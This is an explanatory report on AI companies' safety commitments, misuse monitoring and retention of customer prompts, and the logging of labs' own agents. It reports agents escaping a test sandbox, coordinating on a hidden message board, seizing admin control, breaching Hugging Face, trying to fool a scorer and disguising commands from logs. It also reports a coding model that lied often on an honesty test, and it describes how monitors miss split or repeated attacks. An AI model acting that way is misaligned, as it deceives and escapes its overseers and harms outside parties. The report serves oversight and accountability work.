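In all three cases, the company would be the main judge of whether it had kept its promise, although the public can see when a document is missing.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 and advertised that the model led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins". It did not publish a model card, its term for a system card. On 2 April a spokesperson told Fortune that Google had tested the model before release and that more safety information was "forthcoming". A week later Google still had not published the card, according to *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025).

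Google had made at least three relevant promises. At the White House in July 2023, it agreed to publish a report on every major public model more powerful than the existing state of the art, covering safety evaluations, significant limitations and the results of adversarial testing. Google's own advertising presented Gemini 2.5 Pro as such a model. Later in 2023, Google accepted a G7 code that called for public reporting on the abilities and limits of advanced systems.

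At Seoul, Google promised "public transparency on the implementation" of its safety evaluations. Companies could withhold information that would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree disproportionate to the public benefit, but they were still supposed to share it with their home governments. They also agreed to explain how governments and other outsiders, if any, took part in assessing their models. Fortune asked Google whether the British or American government institutes had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Google did not answer. Nolan and Kahn considered this a possible further breach.

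None of the passages they quote sets a deadline, so Google could argue, though weakly, that a late report still kept the promise. People need a safety report most when they are deciding whether to use a new model, and a company that may publish whenever it likes has promised very little. Google also said it had finished its tests before the release, so it was not waiting for results.

Google published a model card later in April. UK parliamentarians still accused the company that summer of breaking its Seoul commitments, and Google replied that it was keeping them. Nobody had the power under the commitments to settle the disagreement. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, had told Fortune in April that if developers kept falling short of such promises, lawmakers would have to create transparency requirements that companies could not avoid.

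A similar dispute arose in February 2026, this time about Google's own framework. Google had promised new evaluations whenever an update brought "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On 12 February it updated Deep Think, a mode of Gemini 3 for difficult problems. The new version scored 84.6% on a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Gallagher, writing for The Midas Project, asked whether Google had published new risk evaluations. A spokesperson answered that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied, and later said that Google had carried out additional ones.

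A week later Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher suspects that the updated Deep Think had already been running on this new model, unannounced. The timing fits, but it isn't proof, since more computation per question can also raise a model's score. Google's promise required new evaluations whichever model Deep Think used, because an increase from 31.1% to 84.6% is surely material. Google may have done them, but outsiders have only its statement as evidence.

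### xAI's missed deadline

By the time of the summit in France, xAI had only a draft policy, dated 10 February 2025. In the draft, xAI (2025) planned to release an updated version "within three months", or by 10 May. Çelebi (2025) reported in *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now* that The Midas Project had noticed the date pass without a new policy. The final version appeared on 20 August, 102 days after xAI's own deadline and about six months after the Seoul deadline in February.

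The draft offered little protection in the meantime, because it applied only to future models "not currently in development", which exempted any model xAI had started work on by February. In July 2025 xAI released Grok 4 without a safety report, according to Fortune (2025). xAI had not signed the White House commitments, but at Seoul it had promised to disclose its models' capabilities and inappropriate uses. Stelling and colleagues also treat the missing report as a failure to follow xAI's own framework, which called for sharing evaluation results. Whether the draft covered Grok 4 depends on when xAI began developing it.

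Stelling and colleagues report that the draft included specific capability thresholds and that Grok 4's results on cyber tests exceeded them. When xAI published the final policy a month later, it had removed those thresholds. The company may have had a technical reason, but an outsider comparing the two documents would see that it dropped the limits shortly after a model exceeded them.

In the August policy, xAI (2025) described thresholds and procedures that it "may utilize". According to Gallagher, the policy set one clear limit. xAI could not deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which had lied 71.9% of the time on that test.

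xAI's explanation was that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. Gallagher replies that dishonesty may be more dangerous in such a model, because it can act on a computer with less supervision than a chatbot. This seems right, at least for long tasks. A programmer who asks an agent whether it ran the tests needs a truthful answer. And if xAI wanted to exempt coding models, it could have written the exemption into the policy it had published a week before. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49%, just inside the limit.

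In its policy of 31 December 2025, which xAI (2025) says complies with California's frontier AI law, the company still promised to outline quantitative thresholds. The June 2026 policy has none, so xAI could now release a model with the same 71.9% score if it judged the overall risk acceptable.

### Scoring the promises

These episodes show little about how often companies keep their promises overall. Researchers have tried to measure that by scoring many companies on the same questions.

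*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scores all sixteen signatories of the eight 2023 White House commitments on 30 yes-or-no indicators drawn from those commitments. A company got a point if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had done what the indicator described. Two researchers separately scored each of the 480 cases. They agreed on 363, and the whole team discussed the rest.

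The average score was 53%. Google earned 23 of the 30 points and Meta 20, while OpenAI came first with 25. Companies scored worst on the security of model weights, where eleven of them, including Meta, got zero. A zero means only that Wang and colleagues found no adequate public evidence. Some secrecy about security is sensible, and a company with excellent security that kept quiet about it would also score zero.

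The method can also score companies too highly. Meta received the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organisations, although end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents detection of child sexual exploitation. Several companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated audio and images because they made no models that produced either. Wang and colleagues acknowledge both problems, and blame much of the difficulty on the vague wording of the commitments. Their evidence ends three months before the release of Gemini 2.5 Pro, so Google's high score doesn't reflect that dispute.

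Stelling and colleagues scored only what the companies wrote in their frameworks, and gave less credit for phrases such as "we may consider" than for firm commitments. Meta scored 21%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 16%, compared with 34% for Anthropic. xAI scored 22% for identifying risks, which was fairly high for the group, but only 5% for its plans to reduce them. Google DeepMind scored 12% on governance, below Meta's 15%.

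Meta's narrow lead over Google DeepMind depends on what the researchers counted. AI Lab Watch, a project that also considers model cards and safety research, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. Stelling and colleagues say Meta scored higher in their study because its framework was more explicit about threats and monitoring after release. Their organisation, SaferAI, had helped write the framework of G42, a United Arab Emirates company that came third. They disclose this and publish their reasons for every score, so readers can check for favouritism.

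The Future of Life Institute's index, published in July 2026, comes closer to measuring conduct. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, which included safety incidents, treatment of whistleblowers and military work as well as published policies. They used public evidence up to 3 June 2026 and a survey that five companies answered. Each expert could choose how to weight the indicators within a domain, and the institute averaged the grades.

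| Company | White House commitments, to end of 2024 | Text of framework, 2025 | AI Safety Index, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 76.7% | 20% | C |
| Meta | 66.7% | 21% | D+ |
| xAI | Did not sign | 16% | F |
| Highest score | 83.3% (OpenAI) | 34% (Anthropic) | C+ (Anthropic) |

Meta rose from sixth place to fourth in the index, and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. The reviewers criticised xAI's dangerous-capability tests for "gaping holes", including a lack of data on automated AI research, and found that it had no procedure linking a breached threshold to a decision about deployment. They wrote this before the June policy, which does make release depend on a finding of acceptable risk, though xAI alone makes that finding. xAI did not return the survey, for the first time since the first edition.

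The reviewers also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause on their own if a model approached a dangerous limit. One reviewer called this a "moving goalpost". A study that checks companies only against their latest policies would miss such changes, and a company could improve its compliance record by promising less.

Some of the index's grades depend on whether a company agrees or cooperates with the institute. Of the ten indicators for information sharing, one is whether the company answered the institute's survey, and another is whether it endorsed a call to prohibit developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it would be safe and controllable. A company could reasonably refuse to endorse the call and still keep every promise it had made. These are only two of the 37 indicators, though, and could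 not account for most of the gap between Anthropic's C+ and xAI's F.

All three studies rely heavily on what companies choose to disclose. The Future of Life Institute also uses journalism and whistleblower reports, but it says it cannot independently verify companies' claims and has to assume their official reports are truthful. Its reviewers could therefore mark Google down for having no formal audit, but they could not inspect the additional tests Google says it ran on Deep Think.

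## Keeping customers' prompts for misuse monitoring

Outsiders could show that Google and xAI were late by checking the dates. A promise to monitor for misuse is much harder to check, because the evidence is customers' private prompts and the model's answers. In June 2026 Anthropic began keeping that text for 30 days whenever anyone used its most capable models, including businesses with contracts under which it stored nothing. Many of these businesses objected, and OpenAI offered such customers an alternative. By late November Anthropic was testing a system that leaves the text in the customer's own storage.

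### From a prompt to a suspended account

Monitoring begins while the model is still answering, with classifiers that can block an exchange. They check every request, so they have to be fast and cheap to run. Anthropic and OpenAI also apply them to customers with zero data retention (ZDR), because the classifiers don't need stored text.

A slower stage analyzes stored exchanges together. A stronger model can reread exchanges with uncertain classifier results, and software can compare requests from different days or accounts. According to C# Corner's *Safeguarding Claude*, Anthropic also combines summaries of many interactions to find large-scale harms such as influence operations. A single political comment looks ordinary, but a combined summary might show two hundred accounts requesting versions of the same invented story.

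If the software flags something, a person may read it. Reviewers can confirm real misuse and dismiss false alarms, which automated systems still do imperfectly. OpenAI shares some flagged content with an outside contractor's platform, which keeps samples only during the review. The company might then warn the customer, suspend the account or retrain its classifiers to recognise the method used. A suspension could cut off a hospital or a bank from software it relies on, so it should require stronger evidence than a decision to investigate further.

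Some misuse can't be detected at the first stage. In Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*, Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave the example of someone who asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, then asks about remote access or what security tools can detect in a later one. Either question could come from a student. In "best-of-N" jailbreaking, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping that one gets through. A thief with a business's stolen credentials may send requests that each look like the business's normal work.

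Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026) summarises a more elaborate case from Anthropic's September threat report. An AI agent attacked roughly 50 organisations by delegating tasks to other agents, and it kept stolen credentials from one session to the next.

### What a longer record adds

A hypothetical example shows how much can depend on how long a company keeps prompts. Suppose one user in a million is a misuser, and one of these misusers prepares an attack by sending 40 requests, spread evenly over 60 days. Each request is only slightly suspicious, because a misuser is just 1.3 times as likely as an ordinary user to send it.

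The odds that this user is a misuser start at about one to a million, and under Bayes' rule each request multiplies them by 1.3. Forty requests multiply the odds by 1.3⁴⁰, or about 36,000. A company that deletes everything after 30 days never holds more than 20 of the requests at once, and those multiply the odds by at most 1.3²⁰, or about 190.

| Requests the company can examine together | Combined factor | Chance that the user is a misuser |
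|---|---|---|
| 1 (no retention) | 1.3 | About 1 in 770,000 |
| 20 (30-day window) | About 190 | About 1 in 5,300 |
| 40 (all 60 days) | About 36,000 | About 1 in 29 |

If the chance that a user is a misuser is 1 in 5,300, a reviewer would have to read the records of thousands of innocent customers to find one misuser. That chance justifies further automated monitoring at most. A chance of 1 in 29 is enough to justify having a person review the case under strict rules, but not suspending the account, since 28 of every 29 such users would be innocent. At this pace, the user would have to make 53 requests, over about 80 days, before they were more likely than not to be a misuser.

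The multiplication assumes that the requests are independent once we know which kind of user is sending them, but real requests come in clusters. A security engineer testing her employer's network may send 40 alarming questions in a fortnight, all for the same innocent reason. If the 40 requests came in ten groups of four, and only the first in each group added evidence, the factor would be 1.3¹⁰, or about 14. The factor for each account would also be about 14 if an attacker split 40 independent requests equally among four accounts that the company could not link. Longer retention therefore helps only if the software can identify which requests belong together and which add evidence.

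The calculation doesn't show that anyone has to store the prompts, either. A company could delete each prompt and keep only its score, and 40 scores would still multiply to 36,000. Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst quoted in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), points out that security teams have used derived indicators like these for a generation. He adds that a system can't detect behaviour over time without retaining some information.

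Keeping the text is more useful when the original score was wrong, because a later request may show that an earlier one was less innocent than it seemed. The company can also search the text for past uses of a newly discovered trick, though 30 days could be short for that.

Anthropic has not publicly explained why it chose 30 days. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026) notes that the company argues only for storing data "for a meaningful period of time". Sholto Douglas, a member of Anthropic's technical staff quoted by The Stack, wrote that unusual activity is much easier to detect "over hours or days of behaviour". Hundreds of variations on one prompt would probably show up within a day, but detecting a patient spy might take more than a month. Thirty days is a plausible compromise, but outsiders can't tell how much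 less misuse Anthropic would detect if it kept data for seven days, or how much more if it kept data for ninety.

### Anthropic's 30-day rule

The rule took effect on 9 June 2026, the day Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* applies it to Mythos-class models and to future models of similar ability that the company designates as "covered". By 9 November, Anthropic had designated versions 5, 5.1 and 5.2 of both Fable and Mythos. The rule applies on every platform, so customers cannot avoid it by buying access through Amazon, Google or Microsoft.

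Anthropic already kept inputs and outputs from consumer accounts and from its ordinary business chat service. The rule therefore affected only organisations with ZDR. They could keep using older models without retention, or turn retention on for a single workspace and leave it off in the others. If they did neither, Anthropic's systems rejected their requests to the new models. Anthropic holds the retained text for customers who use its own platform, but on Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud's Agent Platform, the text stays in the cloud provider's environment.

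Anthropic's stated purpose for keeping the data, "to support our safety work", could cover many uses, but the company promises never to train models on the data without the customer's express permission. Automated systems assess the text, and by default no employee can read it. A small set of approved reviewers can gain access through a controlled process, for example after the software flags something as potentially harmful. A tamper-proof log records every access, and reviewers cannot suppress its entries.

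The rule gives flagged content only as an example of a reason for access, so it allows other reasons. But the log does protect against casual snooping. Eligible organisations can also get audit logs showing when someone has looked at their data, and they may hold the encryption keys themselves.

Deletion is automatic after 30 days, with exceptions for flagged content and legal requirements. Anthropic's *API and data retention* says the company may keep the inputs and outputs of a flagged session for up to two years, even for a customer with zero data retention (ZDR). Anthropic could therefore store a session flagged by mistake for up to two years, despite having promised to store nothing. Anthropic's current *Covered Models* list also describes 30 days as a minimum, although it still promises automatic deletion afterwards.

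ZDR already had exceptions for features that cannot work without storage. Anthropic keeps the results of batch jobs for 29 days and uploaded files until they expire or the customer deletes them. It also keeps transcripts from its managed agents, unless the customer hosts them, until the customer deletes them. A customer who uses one of these features gives up zero retention for that data.

### The customers who would not accept it

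Businesses had practical reasons to object. If a bank lets Anthropic store its prompts, Anthropic becomes another company holding the bank's client data. The bank may then have to notify those clients, rewrite contracts and satisfy its own rules about storing sensitive material. Law firms and drug companies have to follow rules about who may read privileged documents or safety reports, and an Anthropic reviewer might not qualify, even if Anthropic carefully logged the access.

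Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, reports that the retention rule led companies like Microsoft to restrict internal use of the models. Microsoft was also selling access to them through its cloud service. Willing reports that many financial, healthcare and legal firms could not adopt the models, partly because of European data-protection law.

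The rule was meant to make the model safer, but it also deprived the public of some independent information about what the model could do. The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests AI systems on puzzles it keeps private, declined to run its verified tests of Fable 5 because Anthropic would have kept a copy of the questions for a month, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*.

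Anthropic had expected resistance to retaining prompts. In its August Risk Report, it called retention "essential to detect and prevent sophisticated attacks that span multiple requests", but warned of serious risks to its business, "especially if competitors do not follow". On 19 August, days after Anthropic published the report, OpenAI reaffirmed that eligible business customers could use its frontier models with zero data retention. The next day, Anthropic staff confirmed that the company was working on its own system.

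### The September revision

On 1 September, Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* announced a replacement called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS). Until EFS was ready, eligible customers could use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with ZDR. Anthropic later extended this temporary option to Fable 5.2. The option covers customers' own internal business applications, and companies with certain products built on Claude may offer it to their business customers under terms agreed with Anthropic. Anthropic can change or withdraw the option, including in response to misuse. The 30-day rule still applies to everyone else who uses these models.

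Anthropic called retention essential in August, but less than three weeks later it offered some customers the models without it. Limiting the offer to eligible organisations reduces the risk, since a large bank is unlikely to be planning a cyberattack. But one of Anthropic's reasons for retention was the theft of enterprise customers' credentials, which it said was difficult to detect without monitoring traffic. Someone who stole a key from a customer with temporary ZDR would face only the request-by-request checks that Anthropic had described as insufficient. The company was probably responding to competition, although it also had good evidence by then that many customers would not use the models with retention.

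Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy allows this kind of change if the company tracks and reports it. The next Risk Report should therefore include how many customers used the models without retention and how that affected the risk. The policy doesn't specify how much detail Anthropic must give.

### Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

EFS entered public beta on 23 November. It keeps the 30-day requirement but stores the text in the customer's own cloud storage. After the model answers, the system writes an encrypted record there and promptly deletes its temporary copies. The record can include the prompt, the response and the model's reasoning. The customer sets the access policies and holds the encryption keys.

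Automated software then examines the stored records for patterns, looking for attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons, signs of stolen credentials, and agents that go beyond what their users intended. Jon Turow, who leads safeguards for Anthropic's most advanced models, says this happens in occasional 15-minute scans (quoted in Metz, *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*). Anthropic has not said how far back each scan goes.

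When the software finds something, it creates a "Safety Case", which here means an alert file, not the structured safety argument that Google DeepMind and OpenAI mean by the term. According to Abdullahi, in *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta*, a case includes the category of harm, its status and the ID numbers of the flagged transcripts, but no prompts or responses. The customer's security team investigates and reports back to Anthropic, which receives an alert and some metadata but cannot read the text. Anthropic also promises not to use the data to train models or classifiers.

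Bridgewater, Salesforce and Stripe evaluated the system privately before the beta. Eligible customers can now use it through Anthropic, Amazon and Google. Support for Microsoft's platform is still to come. On Anthropic's platform, it covers only ordinary requests to the model. Exame's *Empresas poderão usar o Claude sem deixar dados com a Anthropic* (2026) explains that it does not automatically extend to uploaded files, batch results or managed-agent sessions.

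EFS solves the customers' main problem, because employees already cleared to see privileged material can do the review. It also makes the customer responsible for deciding whether a flag is real. That should work well when the threat is a thief or a rogue employee, since the customer is the victim and wants to catch them, but less well if the customer is careless or hostile. For example, a company that had sold its access to a hacking group would itself receive the alert about the hackers. Anthropic would know that the alert existed and could ask questions, but would have no transcript to check the answers against.

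The customer may have trouble checking too. Exame reports that, according to the documentation, the customer's own staff cannot directly read the stored records because they are in a protected format. A security team may therefore need separate, readable logs to see what the flagged transcripts contained. That could leave a firm with two copies of its prompts, even if it chose zero retention to have fewer.

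The monitoring may also miss attacks that involve several customers. Anthropic originally argued that it had to compare data "across time and accounts". If each customer's records sit in separate storage under separate keys, the software may be able to check only one customer's part of a campaign. Anthropic could still compare the alerts and metadata it receives, but an attacker who stayed below the alert level at each of five companies might leave nothing to compare.

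### OpenAI's terms

By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days for most uses of its API, which businesses use to connect their own software to its models. The logs may contain prompts, responses and data derived from them, such as classifier scores. OpenAI can keep the logs longer if the law requires it or if doing so is reasonably necessary to protect its services or any third party from harm. This default is close to Anthropic's rule for covered models, but approved customers can opt out of it.

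They can do so through Modified Abuse Monitoring, which removes customer content from the logs but leaves the storage that some features need. ZDR, the other option, removes the content from the logs and also turns off storage for some features that would otherwise save responses. Either way, the customer becomes responsible for making sure its users follow OpenAI's policies. OpenAI still keeps images for manual review if a classifier flags them as possible child sexual abuse material, because the law requires it to report such material.

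OpenAI also reserves the right to withdraw these arrangements from specific customers for particular models, after telling them in writing. It may then use Private Retention, which keeps content in encrypted logs on OpenAI's infrastructure and excludes human review unless the law requires it. If OpenAI considers it reasonably necessary for investigating or preventing severe risks, it may instead use Safety Retention, which lets people review content that its classifiers have flagged. OpenAI's commitment to ZDR is therefore less absolute than its August announcement suggested, but the ability to retain a suspicious customer's data is valuable because it lets OpenAI investigate one case without storing everyone's prompts in advance. The drawback is that retention starts only after something has raised suspicion, and the customer learns from the written notice that it has started.

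### Private Safety Processing

OpenAI's equivalent of EFS is Private Safety Processing (PSP), which it previewed in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). Automated systems examine related interactions together, reading the text from storage that the customer controls. OpenAI also announced a version in which OpenAI stores the text and the customer holds the keys. OpenAI's documentation now lists PSP as an option for ZDR customers who set up the necessary storage.

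When PSP identifies a risk, the customer receives a full alert, while OpenAI receives only the category of activity and its severity. OpenAI can use this information to decide whether to act against the account, and the customer can appeal by sharing the underlying text.

This arrangement protects privacy well but makes mistakes harder to correct. In the example above, the software could have 40 suspicious requests and still be wrong 28 times out of 29. A human reviewer with access to the text could clear most of the innocent users quickly. A company that sees only "cyberattack, high severity" would have to trust the software or ask the customer for the material that PSP is meant to keep private. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to monitor for AI misuse* noted in August that OpenAI had given few details about false positives.

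| Arrangement | Where prompts and answers stay | Human review by the AI company |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, default for covered models | With Anthropic or the cloud provider, for at least 30 days | Approved reviewers, with logged access |
| Anthropic, temporary ZDR | Not stored, apart from flagged content and legal exceptions | Possible for content Anthropic keeps |
| Anthropic, EFS | In the customer's cloud, for 30 days | None |
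| OpenAI, default API logs | With OpenAI, for up to 30 days in most cases | Possible |
| OpenAI, ZDR | Not stored, apart from flagged images | Only for those images |
| OpenAI, ZDR with PSP | In storage the customer controls | None unless the customer shares the text, apart from flagged images |
| OpenAI, Safety Retention | Flagged content stays with OpenAI | Yes |

OpenAI is also testing private inference, which would hide prompts and answers from the company even while its model processes them. Today, both companies' systems must handle readable text at some point. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* distinguishes a promise that employees can't read the data from a promise that the company's systems can't. An attacker who took control of those systems might be able to read the data even if employees can't.

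### Consumers and the New York Times order

None of these business arrangements apply to personal accounts. In 2025, Anthropic set retention at five years for consumers who let it train on their chats and 30 days for those who did not. That year, OpenAI kept an ordinary ChatGPT conversation until the user deleted it, then erased it within 30 days unless it had a legal or security reason to keep it.

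A court suspended that second promise in 2025. In The New York Times's copyright lawsuit against OpenAI, the judge ordered the company to preserve chat logs that it would normally have deleted, including conversations that users had already deleted. Those users were not parties to the lawsuit. OpenAI had not broken its own terms, since companies always make deletion subject to the law, but someone who had deleted a medical question expecting it to be gone soon was still worse off.

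OpenAI said the order did not affect ZDR customers because it had never stored their data. This is a strong argument for not keeping text at all. If a company deletes text after 30 days, a court has 30 days in which to intervene, and it has much longer if flagged sessions are stored for two years. Moving the records to the customer's cloud reduces the AI company's exposure, but a court could still order the customer to hand them over. It is less clear whether someone suing Anthropic or OpenAI could obtain records in a customer's storage, and as of early September neither company had addressed the question.

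### Checking retention, deletion and use

A customer can check some of this for itself. Under the 30-day rule, it can see that requests to a covered model fail when retention is off. Under EFS, it can see encrypted files arrive in its own storage, check its audit logs for when something opens them, and confirm that they are gone after it deletes them. It still has to trust Anthropic or the cloud provider about the temporary copies. A customer with ordinary ZDR can't check from outside whether its data is being kept.

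If the company gives them access, auditors can check more, such as whether a deletion program runs on schedule and whether staff can bypass the access log. OpenAI lists one self-assessment, a SOC 2 report and three ISO certifications, which cover how an organisation manages security, privacy and AI. These certifications give customers some reason to trust the company's controls, but they do not measure how much misuse the monitoring catches. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had published an independent audit of its new design by early September. OpenAI has since written a technical white paper on PSP, which experts can criticise, but it is still the company's own description.

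Technical proof may eventually replace some of this trust. With remote attestation, a computer produces signed evidence of exactly which software it is running. A customer could use that evidence to confirm that the program scanning its records was one that outsiders had inspected and found unable to send the text elsewhere. Tetali, who leads the relevant team at OpenAI, argues in *Improving Safety with Privacy* that such methods can offer stronger guarantees than policy alone, but also lists unsolved problems, including appeals, incidents and software updates. Updates are difficult because misuse detectors have to change often to keep up with attackers, and someone would need to inspect each new version.

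The monitoring's effectiveness is the hardest thing to check. The announcements of EFS and PSP give no detection or false-alarm rates. Anthropic's report on the attack against 50 organisations is good evidence that misuse can span many sessions, but published successes are not evidence about the attacks the company missed.

Either company could measure this without exposing customers' prompts. It could hire a team to stage attacks over several weeks and across several accounts, mix them with realistic innocent work, and report how many the system caught with windows of one day, seven days and 30 days. It would also need to report how many innocent accounts the system flagged, since a system could catch every attacker by flagging everyone. The results could reveal weaknesses to real attackers, so an outside evaluator might have to publish only the overall rates. Those rates would still help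 customers judge whether a month of storage made them any safer.

Anthropic's public Roadmap, which no longer has a goal on data retention, would be a natural place for a target of this kind.

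## Logs of the labs' own AI agents

When an AI company keeps records of its own agents, there is no outside customer, such as a bank or law firm, to object. The agents work on the company's computers and experiments, so it could store everything and read it at any time. But in 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each found that they had held evidence of serious incidents without recognising it.

An agent's transcript contains its instructions, its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out as it works), the commands it ran and the results. Network logs show which outside addresses a machine contacted, and the internal services that agents use also keep logs. The transcript is usually the best evidence of why an agent did something. Network logs are a useful check on the transcript because the agent does not write them.

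### "Eyes on everything"

Anthropic's main promise about these records is a Roadmap goal called "Moving toward an 'eyes on everything' state". The company aims to build comprehensive, central records of all its critical AI development and use AI to search them for security threats and worrying behaviour by employees and AI models. The plan in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also includes searching for training methods or data that conflict with Claude's constitution.

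Anthropic has kept the goal's wording and target date of 1 January 2027 since at least May 2026. As of 24 November, it had not graded the goal or posted a progress update.

Outsiders will struggle to judge the eventual grade. The public text doesn't define "critical" or "comprehensive", specify how long Anthropic will keep the logs, or give anyone outside the company a right to inspect them. The full Roadmap, which goes to full-time staff, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, may be more precise. The goal's title refers only to "moving toward" this state, and Anthropic could claim to have done that with large gaps remaining. However, the policy and a later part of the Roadmap refer to achieving it. The goal would be easier to check if it specified the share of agent activity that Anthropic records, how many months it keeps the records and how soon they are usually read.

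In October, Anthropic wrote that it had stopped routinely running a related check, which looked for conflicts with the constitution in a sample of its training data. It said the check had found nothing that other reviews missed. A later re-run also found nothing. Cutting back the check is a sensible way to save effort if the other reviews are good, but outsiders can't see them.

### What the companies were monitoring

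Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report described a system that used AI models to review agents' work, mostly after the agents had acted. The system focused on coding agents and actions with real effects, and sampled only a very small part of most other internal traffic. Software then removed likely false alarms, leaving about 50 cases a week for researchers to read. Anthropic's February report also listed checks on proposed code changes, security monitoring and informal observation by staff.

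Anthropic acknowledged in August that the monitoring did not cover all use of agents and that there were simple ways to disable it. The company described the specific weaknesses only in the unredacted version. This is a good use of redaction, since a public list could help an attacker or one of the agents get around the monitoring.

The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a different gap that Anthropic disclosed in the same report. From May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons did not run on contractors' chats, a large category of internal use.

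Anthropic admitted in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that its security work that spring had overlooked model evaluations, especially those run by outside partners. It had monitored some high-risk evaluations live, but for most it had only run automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards. By 31 August it had added a classifier that can respond to an agent's attempt to leave a test environment by blocking it, ending the task and alerting a person. It had also extended its after-the-fact monitoring to most other internal use of frontier agents.

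OpenAI says it aims to monitor every workload in which its models have tools, including training and testing. It also promised to use much more computing power to monitor chains of thought. It estimates that its current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before its agents broke into Hugging Face in July. That is plausible, but an alert only helps if someone acts on it, and OpenAI had received relevant alerts before the breach.

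### The warnings before the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. The tests ran inside a sandbox (an isolated computing environment), with some safeguards deliberately turned off. Agents escaped the sandbox and, between 11 and 13 July, broke into parts of the production systems of Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that they also reached other outside environments, including one belonging to a customer of the cloud company Modal Labs.

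OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) traces the problem to May, when agents in training began leaving notes for one another on an internal service that supplied them with software. By 26 May, some agents had reached the internet without permission. An OpenAI team noticed both the notes and the internet access around that time.

On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious network activity. Responders traced it to a hacking evaluation and found that the agents were using the software service as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the evaluation did not need to stop. A week later the agents' activity overloaded the service, and on 5 July responders discovered that agents had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI took the service offline, preserved its storage and introduced new restrictions. It resumed cyber evaluations on 7 July, four days before the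 breach of Hugging Face began.

OpenAI therefore had logs, a working alarm and people who investigated it. According to its report, in early July the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board or understand its significance. Different employees had seen parts of the problem, but nobody with the authority to stop the tests had put the parts together. A rule that automatically halts a run after unauthorised internet access might have fixed this where more logging would not, though it would also have interrupted some harmless tests.

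Hugging Face detected the attack itself. It cut the agents off on 13 July and disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, three days before OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own side. OpenAI linked that activity to the intrusion on 20 July, informed Hugging Face and made the incident public the next day.

### What METR and Redwood Research could check

OpenAI then invited two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to investigate on its premises. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their six days of work over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. OpenAI gave the investigators about 1,300 transcripts with raw chains of thought and 1.2 million entries from the message board, which they pieced together into more than 70,000 messages and files. They also questioned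 nine OpenAI researchers. They took no payment, but OpenAI gave them free access to its models for the analysis, of which they used roughly $400,000 worth.

At first the investigators had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. From these they could learn how the attackers behaved, but not how many agents had been involved. After they pointed this out, OpenAI provided 1,196 transcripts chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the message board.

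The investigators tested how complete this set of transcripts was by picking 100 messages from the board at random and looking for the agent that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in the transcripts accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. Some transcripts had pieces missing, so they estimated that the transcripts recorded a bit over 90% of that activity. This was a strong check because the board was a separate record, and an agent missing from the transcripts would still have left messages there.

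About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated on the board, and about 700 had joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol. The chains of thought showed that many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. They also suggested that the agents were trying mainly to learn how the test's automated scorer worked so that they could fool it, and less to steal the answers. Network logs could not have revealed this motive.

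The records had weaknesses that matter for any plan to rely on logs. Individual actions had no timestamps, so the investigators reconstructed the times and checked their method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved. In at least 96 transcripts, an agent had disguised commands so that the record showed one command while a different one ran. All the examples the investigators found were small, obvious tests, but more skilful disguises would have been harder to find. By the time OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, agents had gained control of the system hosting it. The investigators thought it unlikely that agents had altered the messages but could not rule it out.

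Anthropic now signs model outputs across all its internal traffic, but the signatures alone would not reveal that an agent had run a different command from the one in the signed output. To detect that, a company needs a second record that the agent cannot access.

The investigators had six days to review more than a thousand transcripts, most of them extremely long, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading, although copies of the same model had taken part in the attack. The model made errors that the investigators did not catch for some time, and it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing. They noticed no deliberate deception but were not confident that they would have recognized it.

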